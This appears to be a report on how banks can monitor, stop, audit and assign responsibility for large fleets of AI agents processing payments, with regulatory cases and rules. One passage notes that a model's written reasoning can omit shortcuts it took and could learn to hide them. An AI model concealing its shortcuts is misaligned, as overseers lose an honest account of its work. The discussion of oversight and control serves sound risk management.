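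Detailed logs can also become a security risk. NIST warns that companies often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs, where a thief can copy them. One defence is to tie each token to a secret key that stays with the agent, so that a copied token is useless without that key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

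### Running the agent again, or reading its reasons

Investigators could give the agent the same email again to learn why it chose the wrong number, but it may well get the number right the second time.

A language model produces text in small pieces. For each piece, it calculates how likely every possible continuation is, and the software usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness. Turning off the randomness makes the results more alike but not necessarily identical, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two continuations are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can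 change which one is picked, and the agent's later steps build on that choice.

Ten days later, someone may also have corrected the supplier list, and the company that hosts the model may have replaced it with a newer version. The record should include the results of each tool call so that the bank can feed the old results back to the agent instead of letting it search today's list.

The bank learns more by rerunning the same version of the agent on the old inputs many times than by rerunning it once. If the agent picks the wrong account in 60 of 100 runs, the mistake is systematic, and the bank should look for other emails with two invoices. If it never picks the wrong account, its error rate on this email is probably below 3%, and the original mistake may have been a rare slip. The 100 runs cost $19, at $0.19 each.

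Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and BNY logs the rationale for its digital employees' actions. But the model generates this reasoning like any other text, and it can leave out things that affected the answer, such as a shortcut the model took. A developer that penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts may only teach it to stop mentioning them.

An agent's written reasoning can still help investigators find a mistake. If the reading agent wrote that it took the account number from invoice A, but the tool log shows that it opened only invoice B before entering the number, investigators have found where the mistake happened. They should treat the tool log as the evidence and check the agent's explanation against it.

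### Two identities, one model

A bank could apply maker-checker to agents by having reader-0417 draft a payment and checker-0032 approve it. The payment system would release the money after checking that the two names differ, and an auditor would find two identities on every payment.

But both agents may run on the same model. If the checker repeats 60% of the reader's errors, as in the earlier calculation, 240 of the 400 daily errors pass with two approvals each. The bank could have the payment system also compare model versions and refuse an approval from the model that drafted the payment. This would help, though models from different developers also share many errors.

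If the reading agent starts the checker, it may pass along its own conclusion, such as "account number matches invoice", which makes the checker less likely to open the invoice. It would be safer for a separate queue to send the checker the original documents without the reader's notes.

Recording a person's name beside each approval doesn't necessarily mean that person reviewed the request. NIST compares frequent approval requests with a trick in which attackers flood someone's phone with login prompts until the person accepts one. A supervisor who gets constant requests from an agent can similarly fall into the habit of clicking "allow" without reading them. If the log records how long the reviewer spent on each approval, the bank can at least see when someone approves 40 payments in a minute.

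### Watching the whole fleet

A bank can trace a single payment once it knows about an error, but to notice a new fault it has to watch how error, escalation and approval rates change over time.

When errors are rare, a rise in the error rate takes time to detect. Reviewers who sample 3,000 of the centre's records a day will find about three errors at the usual rate of 0.1%. If the bank raises an alarm whenever they find seven or more in a day, it will have a false alarm about once every 30 working days. If the error rate then doubled, the chance of an alarm on any one day would be only 39%, so the bank would take two and a half days on average to notice. By then, the fleet would have made about 1,000 extra errors, even if reviewers caught every error in their samples.

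Escalations give a quicker signal because there are 8,000 of them a day. A sudden rise is easy to notice because the reviewers' queue grows, but a fall may be more dangerous. Of the 2,000 invoices that put the day before the month, the agents would normally escalate about 40. If a model update cuts this to five, the new model may read the dates better, or it may no longer detect ambiguous ones. The centre's total would fall by less than half a percent, too little to notice. The bank therefore has to track the escalation rate for each group of records separately and check a sample of the group's completed records whenever its rate drops.

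A rise in approvals can likewise mean that the agents have improved or that reviewers have become less careful. An institution can distinguish the two by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

A bank can also run the same 1,000 past records with known answers through the fleet every morning, for about $190. This can reveal changes that the model's supplier hasn't announced. Because the records don't change, the bank can compare each answer with yesterday's instead of waiting for a rate to move. The test won't reveal a fault involving a form that a customer introduced last week, because that form isn't in the set.

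Somebody also has to compare the results from every team, or a shared error could look like a few unrelated slips in each.

### How to stop 1,000 instances

Stopping the whole fleet can do more harm than the fault. The date error in the processing centre produces about 40 wrong records an hour, while a full stop would delay 53,000. The bank should hold back the invoices whose dates put the day first and let everything else continue. Withdrawing credentials can't isolate these invoices, because every instance handles some of them. The software that distributes the work has to be able to hold back one group of invoices.

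After a break-in or a bad model update, the fault could be anywhere, so the bank may have to stop the whole fleet. It would first stop handing out new work and tokens. But instances that already have a token may be able to keep working until it expires, because many systems check only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been withdrawn. If tokens last an hour, the fleet could process another 53,000 records. At 15 minutes it could process about 13,000, and at one minute about 900. But with one-minute tokens, the whole fleet would also stop within a minute if the token service broke down. A static key keeps working until someone changes it, which many companies are afraid to do.

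Agents shared between departments are harder to stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a design called VERA that maps who has delegated authority to which agent. When one department withdraws its authority, a shared agent keeps its access as long as it has another independent authorisation. That is sensible if the Ohio wire room no longer needs the repair agent, but if Ohio withdraws its authority because the agent is faulty, the agent will keep working for the other three centres until the bank blocks the agent itself.

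The bank also has to avoid destroying evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, and collecting evidence comes just before shutting down unwanted activity. The agencies wrote it mainly for developers who train and test highly capable agents, which they call "super intelligence agents", but they say it may also apply to companies that use them. Their definition of an incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, so a misread account number wouldn't count. The order is still useful for a bank, because deleting a container also deletes any working notes stored only inside it. The bank should first cut the container off from other systems and copy its contents.

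Each of the 1,000 instances will probably be partway through a record when it stops. One may have sent a payment but not yet deducted the money in the ledger. A clerk who takes over and sees no deduction could send the payment again. To prevent this, the payment system needs a unique number for every payment and must reject any repeats. The log should also show how far each payment got. Even then, sorting out 1,000 half-finished records at three minutes each would take 50 hours, about a day's work for seven people.

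### Undoing the work, and doing it without agents

If a new model version introduced the fault at 8 a.m. and the bank stopped the fleet at 11 a.m., about 160,000 records are suspect. The bank can find them by the version numbers and times in the log, and have a corrected agent or a different model reread them.

Some errors will have spread beyond those records. If the reading agent also saved the wrong account number in the supplier list, next month's payment will go to the wrong company even if the agent preparing it makes no mistakes. To find such errors, the bank must know which records used which earlier data. Booth and colleagues include tracking the origin of data in NIST's planned project, mainly so that companies can judge the risk of an agent's next action. The same tracking would help a bank find and correct affected records after an error.

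The bank can reverse a wrong entry in its own ledger by posting an opposite one, but it can't do that once money has left. The Ohio bank would have to ask the Polish bank to return the $48,000, and the company that received it may already have spent it. The only reliable way to prevent a wrong payment is to catch it before it goes out. If the centre held every record for 30 minutes before putting it into effect, it could cancel about 27,000 records at any moment, though urgent payments would need an exception with closer checks.

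The *Careful Adoption* guidance supports this kind of trade-off. It tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish, an AI company. *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (McMurrough, Skeath and Ramirez, 2026) says the guidance covers any system of one or more agents that relies on an AI model to interpret the world. That would include a payments fleet.

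While the agents are stopped, people have to do the work. If the centre's 66 reviewers each entered 400 records a day, as the clerks did, they could process about 26,000, or less than 7% of the total. They would have to prioritise the payments with the tightest deadlines and leave the rest. Some of them may never have entered a payment from start to finish.

An earlier version of the agent is the easiest fallback if the supplier still offers it, but it won't help when the supplier's whole service is down. A model from another developer could then take over, provided the bank has already tested it with its own instructions and documents. Former clerks could also help if they still work at the bank, though at a bank that follows Mizuho's plan, many will have moved to sales. The bank should have revoked their logins when they changed jobs, and their knowledge of the forms may be years out of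 date.

The bank could keep ten clerks and have them enter a random 1% of records, or 4,000 a day, without seeing the agents' answers. In an emergency they could handle only a small share of the volume, but they could teach others, and they would keep the written procedures current. Comparing their entries with the agents' would also give the bank a daily check it otherwise lacks, by people who don't tend to make the same errors as the model.

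Restarting has its own risks. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend verifying containment before agents resume, and a bank would be wise to begin with a few instances and the fixed set of past records. The backlog will create pressure to go faster. After a one-day stop, about 374,000 records are waiting on top of the next day's 400,000. The bank can double the number of instances within minutes and clear them all in a day, but the agents would then escalate about 15,000 items to reviewers who can handle 8,000.

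## Who answers for a processing error: past cases and current rules

Once the fleet is running again, someone still has to answer for the $48,000 sent to the wrong Polish company. The importer will complain to its bank, and a regulator may ask which manager was responsible, though that manager has probably never heard of the payment. Two cases that predate AI agents show how banks and regulators have handled such questions.

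### Citigroup's $81 trillion entry

In mid-March 2024, a screen for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments totaling $280 to a Citigroup customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), a Financial Times report, describes what happened next.

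Citigroup's technology team told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second official assigned to check the entry also missed the mistake, and in April the bank credited the customer with $81 trillion. Ninety minutes after the payment posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Reversing the entry took several more hours.

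No money left Citigroup. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes the bank's statement that it could not have executed a payment of this size. That is believable, since even Fedwire caps a single transfer at a tiny fraction of that amount.

Maker-checker failed to catch an obvious error here. The amount was more than 500 times Citigroup's market value of about $150 billion. People familiar with the incident blamed the clumsy screen, and someone in a hurry may well mistake a field full of zeros for an empty one. A rule rejecting any amount above, say, $10 billion would have caught the mistake at once and cost almost nothing.

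The third Citigroup employee caught the error by looking at different information, the balances, which worked because the amount was enormous. The same check would miss most of a fleet's errors. When an agent pays $48,000 to the wrong supplier, the bank's books still match the money that left, and an invoice dated 4 March instead of 3 April doesn't change the day's balance.

An agent that sent its request through an API would have avoided the zeros, and Citigroup itself concluded that it should keep replacing manual processes with automated ones. But an agent working on the back-up screen might have left the zeros in place, and a bank's tests could easily omit a screen that hardly anyone uses. If the agent had instead escalated the stuck payments, a person would have had to use the screen, probably with even less practice than the Citigroup employee had. Speed also matters, because the invented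 processing centre handles 80,000 records in 90 minutes.

Citigroup disclosed the error to the Federal Reserve and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the US. Banks don't have to report near misses, so outsiders don't know how common they are. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. The public would probably not hear about similar near misses caused by AI agents either.

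An earlier mistake had heavier consequences because the money did leave the bank. In 2020 Citigroup sent $900 million to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to pay $7.8 million in interest. Lake reports a $400 million fine from the OCC, and Gandel and Franklin write that the mistake led to the removal of the chief executive, Michael Corbat.

### The fine for TSB's chief information officer

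A regulator personally fined one manager at the British bank TSB over a troubled IT migration. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its services from a platform run by Lloyds, its former owner, to a new one. SABIS, an IT company in the same group as TSB, had built the new platform and was to run it. Customers' data arrived intact, but branches, telephone banking and online banking had serious failures. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and lasted until December. According to the Bank of England, TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

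In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. He had breached Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the business they are responsible for meets the regulators' requirements (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). Those requirements included rules on outsourcing, and Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

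About two weeks before the move, SABIS told TSB in a letter that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers contained caveats. In the PRA's view, the letter was partly a statement of good intentions. Abarca nevertheless assured the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was ready. He did not attach the letter and had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' confirmations critically. A few services had already moved to the new platform and run into problems, but he did not make sure TSB formally reassessed SABIS afterwards.

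The PRA based the fine on Abarca's income of £777,357 in the tax year before the move. It took 15% of this, or £116,600, and deducted 30% because he settled early, which left £81,620. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly, and it acknowledged that he had played a key part in postponing the move once already.

A bank that rents an AI model is in a similar position. Suppose the supplier writes that its new version is "at least as accurate on financial documents" as the old one, and the manager of the payments fleet repeats this to the board. If the new version then misreads European dates, the supplier's assurance will be a poor defence. The manager could run an inexpensive test on past records with known answers and report the result. The bank may also depend on several suppliers. It may buy its agent from a software company, which rents the model from a developer, which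 runs it on another company's cloud.

The technical failures at TSB came mostly from faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA blamed Abarca for how he satisfied himself, and then the board, that the supplier was ready, not for failing to find these faults. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a law firm's note, points out that the findings concern his own conduct. They leave open whether a regulator might hold a senior manager liable for the failings of people further down. That question becomes more pressing with agents because an agent can't break a conduct rule, so a regulator that wants to hold an individual responsible has to look to the people above it.

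The comparison with Abarca is limited because he had one big decision to make, on a known date, with months to prepare. The owner of an agent fleet faces a stream of small changes, such as a new model version or a customer's new form, any of which could cause a serious error.

### Which rules reach a payments fleet

The rules on processing errors differ in whom they cover and in how much force they have.

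| Rule | Whom it covers | Does it reach payment agents? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | Banks and most other financial firms | Yes, through the manager in charge | In force for banks since 2016 |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US securities brokers | Only in a broker's business | In force |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers | Only for the records it lists | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers and users of listed kinds of AI | Mostly no | Original date August 2026, delay proposed |
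| US model risk guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | Not enforceable |
| OCC framework | Examiners of national banks | Yes | Not binding on banks |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Financial firms in Singapore | Yes | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EU's DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Yes, as part of the firm's technology | In force since January 2025 |

So the binding rules mostly predate agents and reach them indirectly, while the documents written with agents in mind have little legal force.

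### Who is responsible

Under the UK regime, a bank must divide its main responsibilities among named senior managers. Abarca's written statement of responsibilities, for example, made him answerable for the bank's information technology. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach. The $48,000 payment alone would therefore not be an offence by the manager, but it could become evidence of one if the agents had been mixing up invoices for months and the manager had done nothing.

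The regime is changing slowly, and little of the change is because of AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2026), which regulates financial firms' conduct towards customers and in markets, listed largely administrative changes that took effect on 24 April. For example, criminal records checks are now valid for six months instead of three. In July, Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) described a pending bill that would move much of the regime's detail from legislation into the regulators' own rules. The substance of any larger reform would then depend on those rules.

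The closest American equivalent applies to securities brokers. FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, requires in its Rule 3110 that each firm maintain a system for supervising its staff that is "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must have written procedures and put a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, in charge of each type of business. A principal must also review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing, though the firm can concentrate on riskier transactions.

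The rule would apply to a broker whose agents help settle share trades, but not to the Ohio bank's wire transfer. The rule refers to supervising people, not agents, so in practice the broker has to treat an agent's work as part of a business line for which a principal is already responsible. If 400 agent instances replace 400 clerks in that line, the principal's duty stays the same, but most of the people described in the procedures are gone. The broker would need to rewrite those procedures, because an instruction such as "the team leader discusses repeated errors with the employee" would no longer make sense.

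### What a firm must record

US brokers must also keep many of their records for three or six years, depending on the type, under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or with an audit trail that makes it possible to recreate the original of any changed record. The trail must include the time of every change and, where applicable, the identity of the individual who made it.

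The rule's reference to the individual who made a change is hard to apply to agents. If many copies of an agent share one service account, a broker could argue that recording the account's name is enough, because no individual made the change. A bank or broker that wants a usable record therefore has to go beyond the rule's wording and give each agent its own identity.

The EU's AI Act also requires logging, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and firms that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is far too short for some errors, such as Wells Fargo's miscalculation of attorneys' fees, which affected customers between 2010 and 2018. EU banks must keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require them to be kept longer.

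Few back-office jobs are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The main one is assessing whether an individual is creditworthy. Another is assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Repairing payments, reconciling accounts and reading a company's invoices are not on the list. The Act also leaves out software for detecting financial fraud.

An agent that copies income figures from payslips into a loan file is a borderline case under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules exempt systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later assessment, unless they profile people. If the agent also sorts applicants into good and bad risks, the rules almost certainly apply.

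The software that manages the human reviewers could also fall under the high-risk rules, even where the agents do not. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour. For example, a bank's AI tool could be high-risk if it scores reviewers on how many planted errors they catch, then sends the difficult payments to those with the best scores.

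The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for this group of uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A bank should check the version in force before planning around either date.

### How a firm must test the system

American banks have had guidance on testing their models since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor models, which it defines as complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates. It excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

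The guidance describes how to validate a statistical formula that a bank uses to estimate how many borrowers will default, but it doesn't apply if the same bank has 1,000 instances of an agent entering payments. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's article, points out that under the guidance, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

The guidance isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers. But according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will still criticise weak risk management when they can connect it to unsafe practices or a violation of law. In April, the three agencies said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

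The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November, when it issued a framework for its examiners. In its notice, *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC follows an executive order in using that term for everything that used to be called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and it lists payments among the activities it covers (OCC, 2026).

Its main idea is that controls should depend more on what could go wrong and how much the bank has handed over than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This applies well to the back office, where filling in address fields is simpler work than writing investment research, but a wrong address can send a payment to another country.

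Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework. A bank may assess each use before launch and again after material changes. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who watches and can step in. The second person needs both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". A supervisor who is authorised to stop the fleet, but has to ask the technology department and wait until morning, would lack that practical ability.

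The framework uses the word "may" throughout because it creates no enforceable standards. A bank will still want test results in case its examiner asks for them. US state agencies, which supervise about 79% of the country's banks, have received similar guidance for their examiners. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September.

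In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines that include AI agents from the start. A financial firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The firm would test and monitor the riskier uses more thoroughly. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once the authority issues the final version.

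An inventory is a sensible place to begin, because a bank can't test an agent it doesn't know it has. But neither the Singaporean proposal nor the American framework sets an acceptable error rate, so each bank has to set its own. A fleet that gets 0.1% of records wrong could be excellent for internal filing but unacceptable for large payments.

### When a supplier fails

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, a financial firm that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. The firm must keep a register of its contracts with these suppliers and report major technology incidents to its regulator. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its service.

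For a payments fleet, such a plan requires the bank to test the replacement model beforehand as well as name it. For example, the bank could route 1% of ordinary records through that model all year.

DORA's incident-reporting rules suit outages better than gradual losses of quality. When the bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025, the service kept running. A bank relying on the model might not recognize such a problem as an incident until customers complained, and only then consider whether it had to report one. European supervisors can directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. If many banks rented the same model, one supervisor might spot a problem that each bank sees only in part.

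TSB's case suggests how a British regulator would treat a similar failure. The PRA expected TSB to reassess its supplier when problems appeared. It did not accept that a bank could rely on a supplier because the two belonged to the same group, or because the supplier's subcontractors had signed proper contracts. A bank whose AI model supplier has had recent problems should presumably also reassess it and record the findings.

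### What regulators said about agents in 2026

British regulators have consistently said who is responsible for harm caused through AI, but have been less clear about what that responsibility involves. The FCA does not plan to write AI-specific rules and expects firms to use the existing ones, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. According to the vendor Aveni, the committee's report quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI.

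The FCA's Mills Review, on AI in retail finance, did not change that position. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the senior managers regime stays as it is, though the law firm expects clarification on autonomous AI. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' trials. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects.

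In late November the FCA published a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes the FCA's main concern as agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest "at speed and scale". Much of the page covers personal agents that companies want to offer to consumers, so it gives little guidance on back-office fleets. But the FCA's reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, reported in *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026), applies to both.

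In the spring, the OCC noted that US banks may use agents more for material financial decisions and listed problems such as a lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). By June, regulators were questioning banks about their AI in writing and in conversation, without prescribing anything, according to unnamed sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

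The tone was more urgent by October. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that American and European regulators were looking at agents and at banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. The OCC's framework followed three weeks later.

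### The dispute over named owners

BNY gives every digital employee a human supervisor, and the OCC's framework suggests that banks identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use. If nobody owns the agent that repairs payments, the wire room can blame the technology department for a wrong payment, and the technology department can blame the supplier. A named owner has a reason to ask awkward questions before the launch, and staff know whom to call when something goes wrong.

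Critics reply that naming someone on a form as responsible doesn't give them control. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the complaint that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. Davidson's *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (2026) reports that legal experts want the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers answerable for AI failings.

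The complaint sounds stronger when the fleet is large. Each of the five managers in the invented centre is accountable for 200 instances and 80,000 records a day. At one minute per record, a manager would need 178 working days to read one day's output. When a fault appears, the manager is named as responsible, while the developer who changed the model and the executive who cut the number of reviewers may never have to explain their decisions.

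But the volume isn't new. When the centre had 1,000 clerks and five managers, each manager was also accountable for 80,000 records a day and read almost none of them. But each manager then had 200 clerks, who had their own logins, could explain odd entries, and took some of the blame for careless ones. The clerks' mistakes were also mostly unrelated, so a manager seldom had to answer for 3,000 wrong records with a single cause. Now the manager takes blame that many people used to share, for faults in a model that the manager can't inspect. This seems to me a better argument for the critics than the number of records.

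One reply is that the owner should answer for the system, not for each act. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the UK regime never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. HCR Law reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding of the AI. On this view, the owner needs to know that the agents sometimes mix up invoices, roughly how often, and which check is supposed to catch it, but not why reader-0417 chose the wrong account number.

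The reply fits the TSB case and works well for executives, who decide whether to launch an agent and how many reviewers to pay for. It works less well for a junior supervisor listed beside an agent in the directory. If that person can't refuse a new version or hold back a suspicious group of payments, the critics are right about the job. The OCC's phrase about practical ability to intervene suggests testing this by having the owner try to stop the agent.

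Another reply is to limit how much one person can own. A cap on the kinds of agent makes more sense than a cap on running instances, which a bank could evade by replacing 200 instances with 100 that work twice as fast. Copies of one agent also share the same instructions, so an owner only has to learn them once. Suppose each kind changes once a month, through a new model version or a reworded instruction, and the owner needs half a day to review the test results. An owner with ten kinds would spend five days a month on this, and one with 40 would have time for nothing else. At ten kinds each, Mizuho's list of about 3,000 would need about 300 owners.

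That is feasible for a bank with 50,000 employees, but it divides responsibility for any shared error among many owners. Somebody would still have to be responsible for the templates their agents share.

Owners can also protect themselves with evidence that they took reasonable steps. For a payments fleet, this could include the results of tests on past records, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and the date someone last practised stopping the agents. It should also include what the owner did after each incident. Unlike most of SABIS's letter to TSB, this evidence describes completed work.

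The weakness of this reply is that nobody knows how much evidence is enough. Rundle's complaint about the FCA's findings applies here, and owners will have to guess until a regulator brings a case about a fleet. Some will respond by collecting paperwork, but 300 signed monthly reviews prove little if the owner spent a minute on each.

A good record can also show that someone more senior is to blame. Suppose the owner of the reading agents reported in March that the agents mixed up account numbers when an email had two invoices attached, and asked for a second check that would cost $40,000 a year. If an executive refused and the $48,000 went to the wrong account in June, the regulator would have a reason to start with the executive.
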